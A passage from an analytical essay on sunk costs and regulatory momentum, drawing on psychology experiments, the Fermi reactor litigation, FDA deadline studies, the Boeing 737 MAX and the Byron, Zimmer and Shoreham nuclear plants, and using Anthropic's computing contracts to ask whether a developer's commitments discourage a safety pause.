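The amount built also matters. A government might not build a dam for one house, and in the plant example the reviewer's answer changes only after the owner has spent 20. A developer who wants to rely on the later decision therefore has to spend enough, or count on others to spend it. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who described this strategy in 1981. He wanted to get more plants under construction before opponents noticed, so that by the time they challenged the licences there would be "a million tons of steel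 and concrete in the ground". Arkes and Blumer treat his reasoning as an example of the sunk-cost effect, but he may have been right even about a reviewer who makes no error, because a nearly finished plant costs little to finish. Justice William O. Douglas had warned of something similar in a 1961 dissent about a reactor.

A government can try to solve this problem by committing to a rule. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of a rule that forbids flood relief altogether, and notes that a rule can also set different responses to different circumstances in advance. But people may not believe the rule, because they know the government will want to break it once families live in the houses. A ban on building is easier to believe because officials enforce it while the land is still empty. Similarly, an authority can more easily refuse permission to build a plant than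 keep a promise to refuse approval for a finished one.

In the plant example, even a rather doubtful promise to enforce the standard after construction would be enough to justify including the fix. If the owner puts the probability of enforcement at *p*, leaving out the fix brings an expected profit of 30 − 60*p*, while including it brings a certain 20, so the owner should include it if *p* is above one in six. If the owner believes the threat, nobody has to pay for the wasteful 60-unit repair, and society gets the plant worth 10. The standard's most obvious disadvantage therefore arises mainly when owners don't believe the authority will enforce it.

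Time inconsistency can also hurt investors. Kydland and Prescott's other example is the patent, which gives an inventor a temporary monopoly. Once the invention exists, the public would gain if the government let everybody copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less. Because of this hold-up problem, a rule for reviewers has to protect the developer as well as the public.

### Experiments on the error

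In 1981, two US senators defended the unfinished Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway by arguing that stopping it would waste the money already spent, which one of them put at $1.1 billion. A sound defence would have compared the cost of finishing the canal with its future benefits. Arkes and Blumer opened their paper with the senators' remarks and reported ten experiments on whether ordinary people reason the same way. Nine used questionnaires, answered mostly by college students.

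In the best-known questionnaire, students imagined running an airline company and considering whether to fund an aircraft invisible to radar. A rival had just begun selling a faster and more economical one. When the company had already spent most of a $10 million budget on the aircraft, 41 of 48 students (85 per cent) chose to spend the last $1 million to finish it. When the company had spent nothing and an employee suggested using its last $1 million to start one, only 10 of 60 (17 per cent) agreed.

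This comparison does not isolate the error, because $1 million completes a $10 million aircraft in the first story but has to pay for a whole one in the second, which students could reasonably expect to be worse. Arkes and Blumer therefore repeated the second story with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But starting an aircraft now cost ten times as much as finishing one, so the difference in remaining cost could explain part of the difference in answers. It probably cannot explain all of it, since the rival's better aircraft made even the last $1 million a doubtful investment.

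A field experiment at the Ohio University theatre gives cleaner evidence, though the effect was smaller. The ticket office gave randomly chosen buyers of season tickets a discount of $2 or $7 off the normal price of $15. Among the 54 buyers analysed, those who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets over the first five plays, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Once they had bought their tickets, all the buyers could attend on the same terms, so the price they had paid should have made no difference. The price made no significant difference over the last five plays, which suggests that the effect fades with time.

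The ski-trip questionnaire is harder to interpret. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 trip and a $50 trip for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. But when students imagined winning a free trip and choosing between the same two destinations, 44 of 86 chose the one worth $100. They had no money to waste in that version, so some may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality.

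Arkes and Blumer thought that people continue with bad projects mainly because they don't want to appear wasteful. They also pointed out that people often find a certain loss especially painful and prefer a gamble that might avoid it. A reviewer who refuses a finished plant makes the loss of the investment certain, while approval brings only a chance of harm. A later replication, *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, reproduced two of three studies that Arkes published in 1996 on people's dislike of waste, which gives some support to the first explanation.

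In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) studied how personal responsibility affects investment decisions. He gave 240 business students a role-play about a company's investments, and varied whether they were responsible for an earlier decision and whether it had turned out well. According to Arkes and Blumer, students who felt responsible for the earlier decision put more money into it when it had failed than when it had succeeded. Researchers call this *escalation of commitment*.

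Later attempts to reproduce Staw's result have had mixed success. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no sign of escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists that failure and a mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) set out its methods in advance and found partial support for Staw.

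The wider literature gives more support for the sunk-cost error. Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies in 2012 and found strong evidence that people who have already spent money or time are more likely to continue with a failing project. But a review of published work can overstate an effect if journals prefer positive results, and many such studies can't fully separate the error from a sound reason to continue, which is that a partly finished project costs less to complete. The error probably exists, but its size is uncertain, and the evidence that personal responsibility makes it worse is weaker than Staw's paper suggested.

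### A reviewer who did not spend the money

A safety official hasn't spent the developer's money and may have had no part in the decision to invest it. Arkes and Blumer came closest to that situation when they rewrote the aircraft story to be about somebody else's company, Acme Airlines. With most of the budget already spent, 37 of 58 students (64 per cent) thought Acme should finish the aircraft. With nothing spent, only 2 of 37 (5 per cent) thought it should start. Prior spending still made a very large difference, though these students were less willing to continue than those who imagined running the company themselves.

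An outside reviewer can therefore make the error too, although the Acme story has the same flaw as the original. The students also faced a different decision from a safety reviewer's, because they were choosing whether a company should spend more of its own money on a product that might not sell, not whether to expose the public to danger. They had no legal duty, expert staff or published standard to guide them. The experiment shows that an outsider may dislike waste, but not how often that dislike would outweigh evidence of harm.

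Another result suggests that the influence could be hard to see. Students in the aircraft story also estimated the chance that their product would succeed financially. Their average estimate was 41 per cent when most of the money was already spent and 34 per cent when none was. The doubts about the two budgets apply here too. If reviewers become more optimistic in the same way, they could calculate costs and benefits correctly but from estimates that are too favourable.

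Staw's work is most relevant to reviews with several stages. An official who approved a plant's design shares responsibility for it, and may be reluctant to find the plant unacceptable when it is ready to operate. Giving the later decision to somebody else might help. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested that advice in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. But a new reviewer has to learn about the project from the beginning.

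Teaching reviewers about sunk costs may do little. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students who had covered the idea in their textbook and lectures that term. About a third chose the more expensive trip, almost the same proportion as among psychology students who had never taken an economics course.

### Anthropic's computing contracts

Money can be sunk before anyone has paid it. If a developer must pay for computing capacity even if the capacity goes unused, no decision about a model will save that money. But the developer can still use the capacity for something else.

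Reuters first reported the size of Anthropic's commitments on 29 September 2026, from a confidential draft of the prospectus for the company's initial public offering (IPO). The report, which CNA published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, states that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. It was also the first to report that Anthropic cannot avoid paying about 80 per cent of that amount.

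The 80 per cent probably comes from four of the amounts Anthropic owed: at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31.4 billion to Microsoft, and about $161.2 billion for equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom. These total $413.7 billion, which is 80 per cent of $518 billion. The rest matches the combined amounts for capacity from xAI, up to $84.5 billion, and from AMD, another chip company, about $20 billion. Anthropic could cancel most of the xAI agreement at 90 days' notice, so "at least" describes the $414 billion better than the full $518 billion.

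The Korea Times' version of the story, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), gives $518 billion as the spending planned for the coming year. That is almost certainly a mistake, since the Google agreement runs until 2033 and the Amazon agreement until 2036.

Later totals are higher and cover different things. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, some of it conditional. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion regardless of business conditions. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November listed about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases,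 with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The 80 per cent share refers to the September figure and may not apply to this larger one.

These commitments matter much less to the review of a single model than their size suggests. Suppose a model costs $0.5 billion to train, roughly the estimate for Grok 4, and would bring benefits of $10 billion. A cost-benefit reviewer should refuse it before training if the expected harm exceeds $9.5 billion, and after training if it exceeds $10 billion. The money already spent therefore changes the correct answer only when the expected harm is between $9.5 billion and $10 billion. The computing contracts do not change it, because the developer can use the capacity for another model. Retraining to remove a fault would widen that range, as the late safety fix did for the plant.

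### Do the contracts discourage a pause?

Before Anthropic's shares went on sale, an opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argued that Congress should postpone share offerings by all frontier AI developers until it had created a licensing system. Like Shavell, the article argues that liability fails when the harm is too large for a company to pay for. It adds that limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, is fair only if insurance, regulation or compensation covers the harm a company may do.

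According to the article, fixed computing contracts and quarterly promises to shareholders give a company a powerful reason not to pause, even if its own safety researchers recommend it. Once pension and index funds hold the shares, millions of savers would also have a reason to oppose any slowdown. The article proposed a licence with independent evaluation before deployment, insurance, and a power to order a pause that no computing contract could override. In the meantime, the US Securities and Exchange Commission would ask each company whether its contracts allowed a safety pause without penalty.

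Contract payments alone are a poor reason for a company not to pause. Suppose a company owes 100 for computing this year and will earn 150 if it releases a new model, or 120 if it pauses and keeps selling the old one. The pause costs 30, and the 100 is irrelevant because the company owes it either way. A manager who refuses to pause because the chips would "go to waste" is making the sunk-cost error. But if pausing would cut income to 70 and the company has only 20 in reserve, it couldn't pay the 100, so the debt can force it to release the new model.

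Anthropic is not in that position yet. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover nearly two years of payments at the rate due over the next 12 months, not counting salaries and other expenses. Its finances could worsen as suppliers deliver more capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's customers can leave at any time, while its obligations are fixed.

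The effect of a pause also depends on what the company pauses. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing capacity than it had, so it could probably sell some of the capacity freed by stopping a training run. Holding back a finished model could cost the company more, because over 80 per cent of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, as Yeni Şafak reports. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The pressure to release comes from future sales and would exist even if Anthropic could cancel every contract, although fixed costs make a fall in sales harder to absorb.

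Anthropic's conduct is some evidence against the article's claim. The company disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, so its commitments did not rule out every delay. But a company's voluntary delay reveals little about how it would respond to a long pause ordered by someone else. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a newsletter's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will not slow frontier model development on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together.

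Ordinary shareholders also have little formal power over such a decision. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders' company holds 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, and a trust without a financial interest generally elects a majority of the directors. The law requires Anthropic to balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose. But shareholders can sell, and a falling share price would make raising money more expensive and reduce the wealth of employees who own shares.

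Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 without the delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that day to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and resist business pressure. His promise has the same weakness as a government's promise never to build dams, since he made it before keeping it would be expensive. The founders' voting control makes the promise easier to keep, but no outsider can enforce it.

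Anthropic had already signed the contracts, so delaying the offering would not have removed them. A delay would have kept about $79 billion of new money out of the company, making a long pause harder to afford. The article's case for delay is therefore stronger on the political influence of shareholders than on the contracts. That case may still matter for OpenAI, which has put off its own listing until 2027.

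The proposed power to pause despite a contract deals with the problem more directly, but somebody would have to bear the loss. If the law excused a developer from paying during an ordered pause, the loss would fall on suppliers that had already bought chips and built data centres. Suppliers could charge more under new contracts to cover that risk, but if the rule also applied to existing contracts, the government would be changing the terms after suppliers had spent their money, and they might invest less in future.

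## The argument that investment sways the reviewer

In 1956 a company applied to build an experimental nuclear reactor about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The dispute over its permit reached the US Supreme Court in 1961. In his dissent, Justice William O. Douglas clearly stated the momentum argument, which is that an authority will struggle to refuse a plant on safety grounds once the owner has spent millions building it.

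### A reactor on Lake Erie

The applicant was the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group of 14 electric utilities and 7 equipment manufacturers. It wanted to build a *fast breeder reactor*, a fairly new type that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. Fast neutrons escape from the core into a surrounding blanket of uranium and turn some of the uranium into plutonium, which can fuel other reactors. About two million people lived within 30 miles of the site.

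The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both regulated and promoted civilian nuclear power, required an owner to get a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to operate it. The AEC's committee of safety advisers reported on a proposal from the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC). *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), a U.S. Supreme Court decision, describes that report as "at best noncommittal". The AEC nevertheless issued a provisional construction permit in August 1956, without a public hearing. PRDC could not operate the reactor until it had provided, in a final hazards report, reasonable assurance that operation would not endanger the public.

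Three labour unions objected, and the AEC held hearings for much of 1957. In December 1958 it found reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk. In its final decision, in May 1959, it added that this finding was "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit". It would demand stronger assurance before licensing operation. It also admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. The AEC expected research and experience with other fast reactors to settle the question before PRDC finished building. Building while the research continued would save PRDC several years.

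A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States* (1960). It held that the AEC had to make the full safety finding before construction. PRDC had estimated its costs at about $44 million, and the AEC thought they would probably be higher. The majority warned that after spending on that scale, the pressure to allow operation without adequate assurance "will be great and may be irresistible".

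The judges also relied on this prediction when they decided that they could hear the case. The unions feared an accident during operation, and the AEC argued that its order allowing construction had not harmed them. The D.C. Circuit replied that if PRDC was allowed to build, it would very probably get its operating licence too.

### What Congress had heard

Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry in 1954, during the debate on the Atomic Energy Act. He proposed an amendment that would have barred the AEC from issuing a construction permit until it had completed the procedures for an operating licence. Otherwise, he said, an owner would invest a great deal of capital and there would be "considerable pressure, and justifiably so" to license the reactor. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who was managing the bill, assured him that a permit and a licence were equivalent and that the amendment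 was unnecessary, and Humphrey withdrew it.

His words "justifiably so" fit the plant example in the previous section, which showed that a reviewer who weighs costs against benefits should favour a finished plant more than a planned one. Humphrey's case for early review therefore did not depend on anyone at the AEC behaving badly.

Industry feared the opposite, that a company might spend large sums on a reactor and then be denied the right to run it. Witnesses at the 1954 hearings, including one for PRDC's predecessor, complained that this risk would discourage private investment, which the bill was supposed to encourage. Congress kept the provision, and kept it again when industry asked for a change in 1955.

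In June 1961 the Supreme Court restored the permit by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, found that the Act clearly set out a sequence of permit, construction and licence, and that the AEC could wait until the last step to make its definitive safety finding. He thought this was sensible in a fast-changing field, because engineers might solve today's problems during construction. The AEC had used the same procedure for all nine of its provisional permits for developmental power reactors, and its supervising committee in Congress had never suggested a change. Brennan read Humphrey's amendment as a request for better hearings and notice, which Congress had dealt with elsewhere in the bill.

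Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, read the same exchange as proof that Congress wanted the safety question settled before construction. He wrote that "when millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He attributed this partly to the wish to salvage the investment and partly to the agency's pride, since no agency wants to be responsible for a "white elephant", an expensive plant that never runs.

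The Court was deciding what a statute required, and neither opinion offered evidence about how agencies behave after an owner has spent heavily. Brennan addressed the unions' fear only at the end of his opinion, writing that the Court could not assume the AEC would exceed its powers. The majority therefore settled the legal question without showing that Douglas was wrong about momentum.

### Douglas's premises and Brennan's replies

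Douglas's argument rests on three premises:

1. The owner spends most of the money before the authority makes its final safety finding.
2. That spending gives both the owner and the authority an interest in approval.
3. A legal duty to judge safety alone does not cancel that interest.

If all three are true, an authority will sometimes approve a finished plant that it would have refused at the planning stage on the same safety evidence.

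Nobody disputed that PRDC would spend the money first. Brennan replied that PRDC spent it at its own risk and knew that "all its funds may go for naught". This is a good answer to a later complaint of hold-up, because the AEC had warned PRDC from the beginning. But the warning did not reduce the investment, and PRDC's acceptance of the risk suggests that it expected to succeed. Suppose a reactor costs 44 to build and will be worth 60 to its owner if it runs. The owner should build it only if the chance of a licence is above 73 per cent. PRDC could have been that confident because it trusted its design or because it expected the AEC to be lenient.

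Brennan relied on the law to address the interest in approval. Both PRDC and the government conceded that the AEC had no authority to consider the investment when it ruled on operation. The legal test was whether the public would have adequate protection. That test works much like the fixed cap on harm in the plant example, so any influence the investment had on the ruling would be a mistake.

The AEC still had its own reasons to want the reactor to run. Promoting nuclear power was part of its job until Congress split the agency in 1974. It had also predicted in its 1959 decision that research under way would produce enough data "to justify the issuance of an operating license". Refusing the licence later would have meant admitting that this forecast was wrong, and the escalation of commitment that Staw reported, if real, would make that admission harder.

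Brennan answered the third premise with a list of safeguards. PRDC would have to file a full report on the hazards, and the safety advisers would have to investigate and publish their own. The unions could contest the licence at a hearing and then in court. Even after licensing, PRDC would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

These safeguards would probably stop an agency that openly gave the investment as its reason, but they would do less to stop one that interpreted uncertain evidence too generously. "Reasonable assurance" is a matter of judgement, and courts usually defer to an agency's experts on technical questions. If heavy spending makes officials more optimistic, as it seemed to make Arkes and Blumer's students, their written decision will give a favourable estimate of the risk without mentioning money, and a court will have little to object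 to.

Hearings are more useful against this kind of bias because opponents can bring their own experts. Low-power tests are also more useful because they produce new facts about the reactor, but they take place only after the owner has spent nearly all the money.

Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that the AEC should have made its final finding in 1956, because it did not have the evidence. It would have had to either refuse the reactor, perhaps for years, or approve it on a guess and give up the chance to review it again. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the case for building and researching at the same time had some force, but thought Humphrey's concern had impressed Congress more.

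### What happened to the reactor

The AEC did license the reactor, which PRDC named Enrico Fermi Unit 1, and it achieved its first chain reaction in August 1963. On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising the power, a loose zirconium plate blocked some of the liquid sodium that cooled the core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down, and there was no abnormal release of radioactivity outside the plant. Repairs and investigation took almost four years. The reactor ran again from 1970 until 1972, when PRDC decided to close it for good.

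The licence itself is weak evidence that Douglas was right. Suppose there was a 95 per cent chance that an AEC swayed by the investment would license the reactor, and an 80 per cent chance that an impartial AEC would. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, on learning that the AEC granted the licence, raise their estimate that it was swayed from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent.

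The accident adds little evidence about whether investment swayed the AEC, because an impartial agency can also license a reactor that later goes wrong, and a review of the drawings before construction might have missed a plate that would work loose years later. The accident didn't harm the health of the public, which was the concern of the legal standard, but that doesn't vindicate the AEC either, since an agency can make a careless decision and be lucky. To find out whether investment sways reviewers, researchers need to compare many decisions made under different amounts of pressure.

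### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made enough decisions for this kind of study, although the pressure that researchers have measured comes from deadlines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA fees and the agency works to review deadlines. In the years studied, these were usually six months for priority drugs, which offer an important advance, and ten or twelve months for others. The FDA aimed to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten. If it missed too many, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that helped pay its staff.

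In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved shortly before deadlines set by Congress later had more safety problems. Of the drugs approved near the deadline, 14 per cent later received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, or were withdrawn from sale for safety reasons, compared with 3 per cent of the others. The average review time had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

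FDA staff replied that the data contained mistakes and disputed the result. Carpenter published a correction. He admitted omitting four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 per cent of the 226 others. The gap was still large, but these percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a handful of them could change the result considerably.

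Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They first checked whether deadlines changed the FDA's behaviour, and found that the deadline clearly affected when it approved drugs. For priority drugs submitted after the 1992 law, the rate of approval among drugs still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of that peak. Drugs submitted before the law showed no such peak.

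They then compared the later histories of 337 drugs, allowing for differences such as the disease treated and the company's experience. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have hurried the last stage of its review, when it settles the wording of the label and plans how to manage known risks. They say an agency might hurry to meet a deadline because everyone can see when it misses one and the financial penalty is certain, while the damage from a poor decision may take years to appear.

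In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 analysis contained several clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and accounted for those explanations, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had taken part in the 2008 dispute, so both sides were defending earlier positions.

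*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), a later study by other researchers, again found a link. It followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among those approved near the deadline (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But products that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that speed alone is dangerous. More likely, the FDA approves straightforward drugs quickly and spends longer on doubtful ones, in which case some of the extra problems near the deadline may come from the drugs themselves.

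Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined the effect of informal deadlines. In a sample including the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued 18.6 per cent of their approvals in December, compared with the roughly 8 per cent expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported adverse effects in the United States and the European Union, where such data were available. December drugs did not appear to be more novel or more difficult to review, which makes it less likely that hard cases explain the result. The researchers believe that officials were trying to finish pending work before these dates.

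They roughly estimate that rushed reviews lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not measure how many patients benefited from getting the drugs sooner, so they do not know whether the rush did more harm than good. If regulators are normally too cautious, hurrying might even help.

This research moderately supports the idea that reviewers with a legal duty to judge safety can still be swayed by other pressures. It is much weaker evidence about investment, because large spending by an applicant doesn't reduce the time available for review as a deadline does. The drug companies had also paid for their trials whether the FDA ruled in the fourth month or the tenth, so money already spent can't explain a difference between those months.

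### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is closer to the situation Douglas had in mind, because the manufacturer designs and builds while the regulator is still deciding. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft. Its majority staff published the results in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Two disputes in that inquiry are directly relevant to momentum, though neither caused the crashes.

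One was about the cables that move the MAX's rudder. FAA specialists worried that if an engine broke apart, fragments could cut the cables and leave the pilots unable to control the aircraft. They wanted Boeing to protect the cables better. Boeing objected, and FAA managers accepted that a redesign was impractical so late in the programme and overruled several of their own technical staff.

The other concerned the Boeing 787. Boeing decided to remove some of the metal foil that protected the plane's wings against lightning. FAA specialists objected, and their managers again sided with the company. By the time the FAA approved the change, Boeing had already built about 40 aircraft with the new design.

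If the FAA had refused in the 787 case, Boeing would have had to modify about 40 aircraft. Boeing created that expense itself by building before it had an answer, much as the nuclear executive quoted in the previous section hoped to do with steel and concrete. The case fits Douglas's argument well, but it doesn't prove that the FAA made a mistake. The managers may have honestly thought the remaining protection was sufficient.

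The rudder case is more ambiguous. The aviation rules allow arguments about practicality, so the FAA could legally consider the cost of a redesign, whereas the AEC could not consider PRDC's investment. The redesign had probably become more expensive as the programme advanced, as the late safety fix did in the plant example. Whether the FAA was right to accept Boeing's objection depends on how likely an engine fragment was to cut the cables, which the specialists and managers disagreed about.

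Most of the inquiry's findings concern other failures. The crashes began when flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) reports that the investigators blamed engineering failures, deception by Boeing and significant errors in government oversight. Even an impartial regulator would make bad decisions if a company hid important facts. Some of the people who checked the MAX for the FAA were Boeing employees, which the law allows, and they had a reason to please their employer even before it spent any money.

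The inquiry listed production pressure first among its five themes, according to Security Management's *U.S. House Committee Releases Report on Boeing's 737 MAX*. Much of that pressure came from the pursuit of future sales. Boeing was competing with Airbus and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. This gave Boeing a reason to play down the new software, but the discount was not a sunk cost, because Boeing would owe it only if regulators required the training.

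The committee also chose to investigate the programme because it had ended in disaster. It had no reason to collect cases in which the FAA insisted on an expensive late change and Boeing complied. The FAA did eventually resist financial pressure. It grounded the MAX in March 2019, after many other regulators had done so, and kept it out of service for 20 months while Boeing lost billions of dollars. By then, however, two crashes had provided evidence of the danger.

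### Refusals after heavy spending

Investment does not always decide the outcome of a review. In January 1984 a licensing board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had inherited the AEC's regulatory work, denied an operating licence to the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois. Its owner, Commonwealth Edison, had spent more than $3 billion and had almost completed the first of two reactors. The board had lost confidence in the company's *quality assurance*, the inspections and records that show whether workers have built a plant as designed.

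In May an NRC appeal board set the refusal aside and sent the case back for more evidence, mainly from a programme in which the company rechecked work by inspectors whose qualifications were in doubt. After further hearings, the licensing board decided that the work was adequate and cleared the way for a licence in October.

The licensing board changed its answer only after it saw evidence that was missing the first time. Asking for that evidence was reasonable, since a refusal would have wasted a plant that might be sound. Douglas might still have said that the NRC had protected a $3 billion investment from its own board's decision. The case also shows that the safeguards Brennan listed can have some effect. Local opponents used the hearings to challenge Commonwealth Edison's workmanship, and the company had to defend the reinspection in public. The Shoreham plant on Long Island is a less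 useful example because it closed after the NRC had agreed to license it.

Drug regulators refuse finished products much more often. Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate that the FDA approves only about 60 per cent of new drug applications, although companies have typically spent five to ten years on human trials by the time they apply. This is good evidence that an authority can routinely turn down applicants who have already invested heavily.

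It may not tell us much about reactors, though. A refused drug leaves no unused building for voters to ask about, and the FDA considers so many drugs that no single refusal defines its reputation. Refusal is also often temporary. Carpenter and colleagues point out that when the FDA rejects a drug before the deadline, it often just sends the work back to the company, at much less risk to its own reputation. After heavy spending, a reviewer may find it fairly easy to delay approval but very difficult to refuse it permanently.

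### Applicants who give up first

Formal refusals are also a poor measure of how strict an authority is. An owner who expects a refusal can save time and money by withdrawing, and the withdrawal does not count as a refusal. This is a *selection problem*, in which the cases available for study differ systematically from the missing ones.

The Zimmer nuclear plant in Ohio shows how much a count of refusals can leave out. In November 1982 the NRC stopped safety-related construction there because it seriously doubted the quality of the work. The owners said the plant was 97 per cent complete, and they had spent about $1.7 billion. In January 1984, a few days after the Byron refusal, they announced that they would convert the plant to coal. The NRC never had to rule on the operating licence, but its order to stop work had a larger effect on Zimmer than the formal refusal had on Byron.

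Suppose 100 plants are nearing completion and 20 are unsafe. Under a strict authority, the owners of 18 unsafe plants withdraw because they expect to lose. The authority then refuses the other 2 unsafe plants and approves the 80 safe ones. Under a lenient authority, nobody withdraws, and it refuses 2 unsafe plants and approves the remaining 98.

| | Strict authority | Lenient authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
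| Unsafe plants withdrawn | 18 | 0 |
| Plants refused | 2 | 2 |
| Plants approved | 80 | 98 |
| Approval rate among plants ruled on | 97.6% | 98% |
| Unsafe plants approved | 0 | 18 |

The two authorities have almost the same approval rate and the same number of refusals, yet one has let 18 unsafe plants operate. A critic who sees approval rates of 98 per cent as proof of momentum could therefore be wrong, as could an agency that cites its occasional refusals as proof of independence.

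Early review can similarly make a strict authority look lenient. If it rejects poor designs before construction, the plants that reach the final stage will be better than average and should mostly pass. The drug-deadline studies are also limited, because they compare approved drugs only with other approved drugs. Cohen and colleagues could not observe when regulators rejected drugs, so they could not tell whether officials became more willing to approve in December or finished more cases overall, including rejections.

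A better test would follow every project from its first application, including those later abandoned, and compare how the authority treated the same kind of defect after different amounts of spending. Researchers would also have to find defects that cost about the same to fix early and late, because a higher repair bill can justify leniency by itself.

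## Permission to build before permission to operate

Many laws separate permission to build a plant from permission to run it. Once the plant is built, the authority may feel pressure to let it run, and the owner, who has already spent the money, is vulnerable to new demands. The risk of such demands, known as hold-up, can stop a worthwhile project from ever starting.

Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and will earn its owner 130. Before construction, the owner would drop the project if anybody demanded more than 30 in extra taxes or equipment. After construction, the owner would accept a demand for 90, since running the plant would still bring in 40 and closing it would bring in nothing. The owner would lose 60 on the project overall. An owner who expects this won't build, even if the plant would have been good for everyone.

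### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company, a New York electric utility, received a construction permit for its Shoreham reactor in 1973. It had expected to spend less than $100 million but eventually spent about $5.5 billion.

While the Long Island plant was under construction, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led the NRC to require an evacuation plan for the area within about ten miles of each reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that nobody could evacuate its part of Long Island safely, and refused to help prepare a plan. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county. The utility wrote its own plan but had no police and no authority over the roads.

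The NRC allowed Shoreham to operate at low power in 1985. Two years later it changed its rules so that it could accept a utility's own emergency plan when local officials refused to take part, on the assumption that those officials would do their best in a real emergency. It granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989. By then the utility had agreed with the state to close the plant and sell it for $1, in return for a series of electricity price increases. Shoreham never operated commercially. Because the low-power tests had made the reactor radioactive, dismantling it cost almost $200 million more.

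Both risks appear in this case. The NRC relaxed a rule that was keeping a finished plant from getting its licence, as Justice Douglas would have predicted in 1961, although the NRC could reply that local governments should not have a veto over federal licences. The county and the state withheld the cooperation the plant needed, which for the investor was hold-up. The officials still had a good reason, because Three Mile Island was new evidence and Long Island has few roads for an evacuation.

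Hold-up doesn't explain the whole loss. New York's utility regulator found that the company had spent about $1.4 billion of the cost imprudently. The company's customers also bore part of the loss, because they paid for much of the plant through their electricity bills.

### From two reactor licences to one

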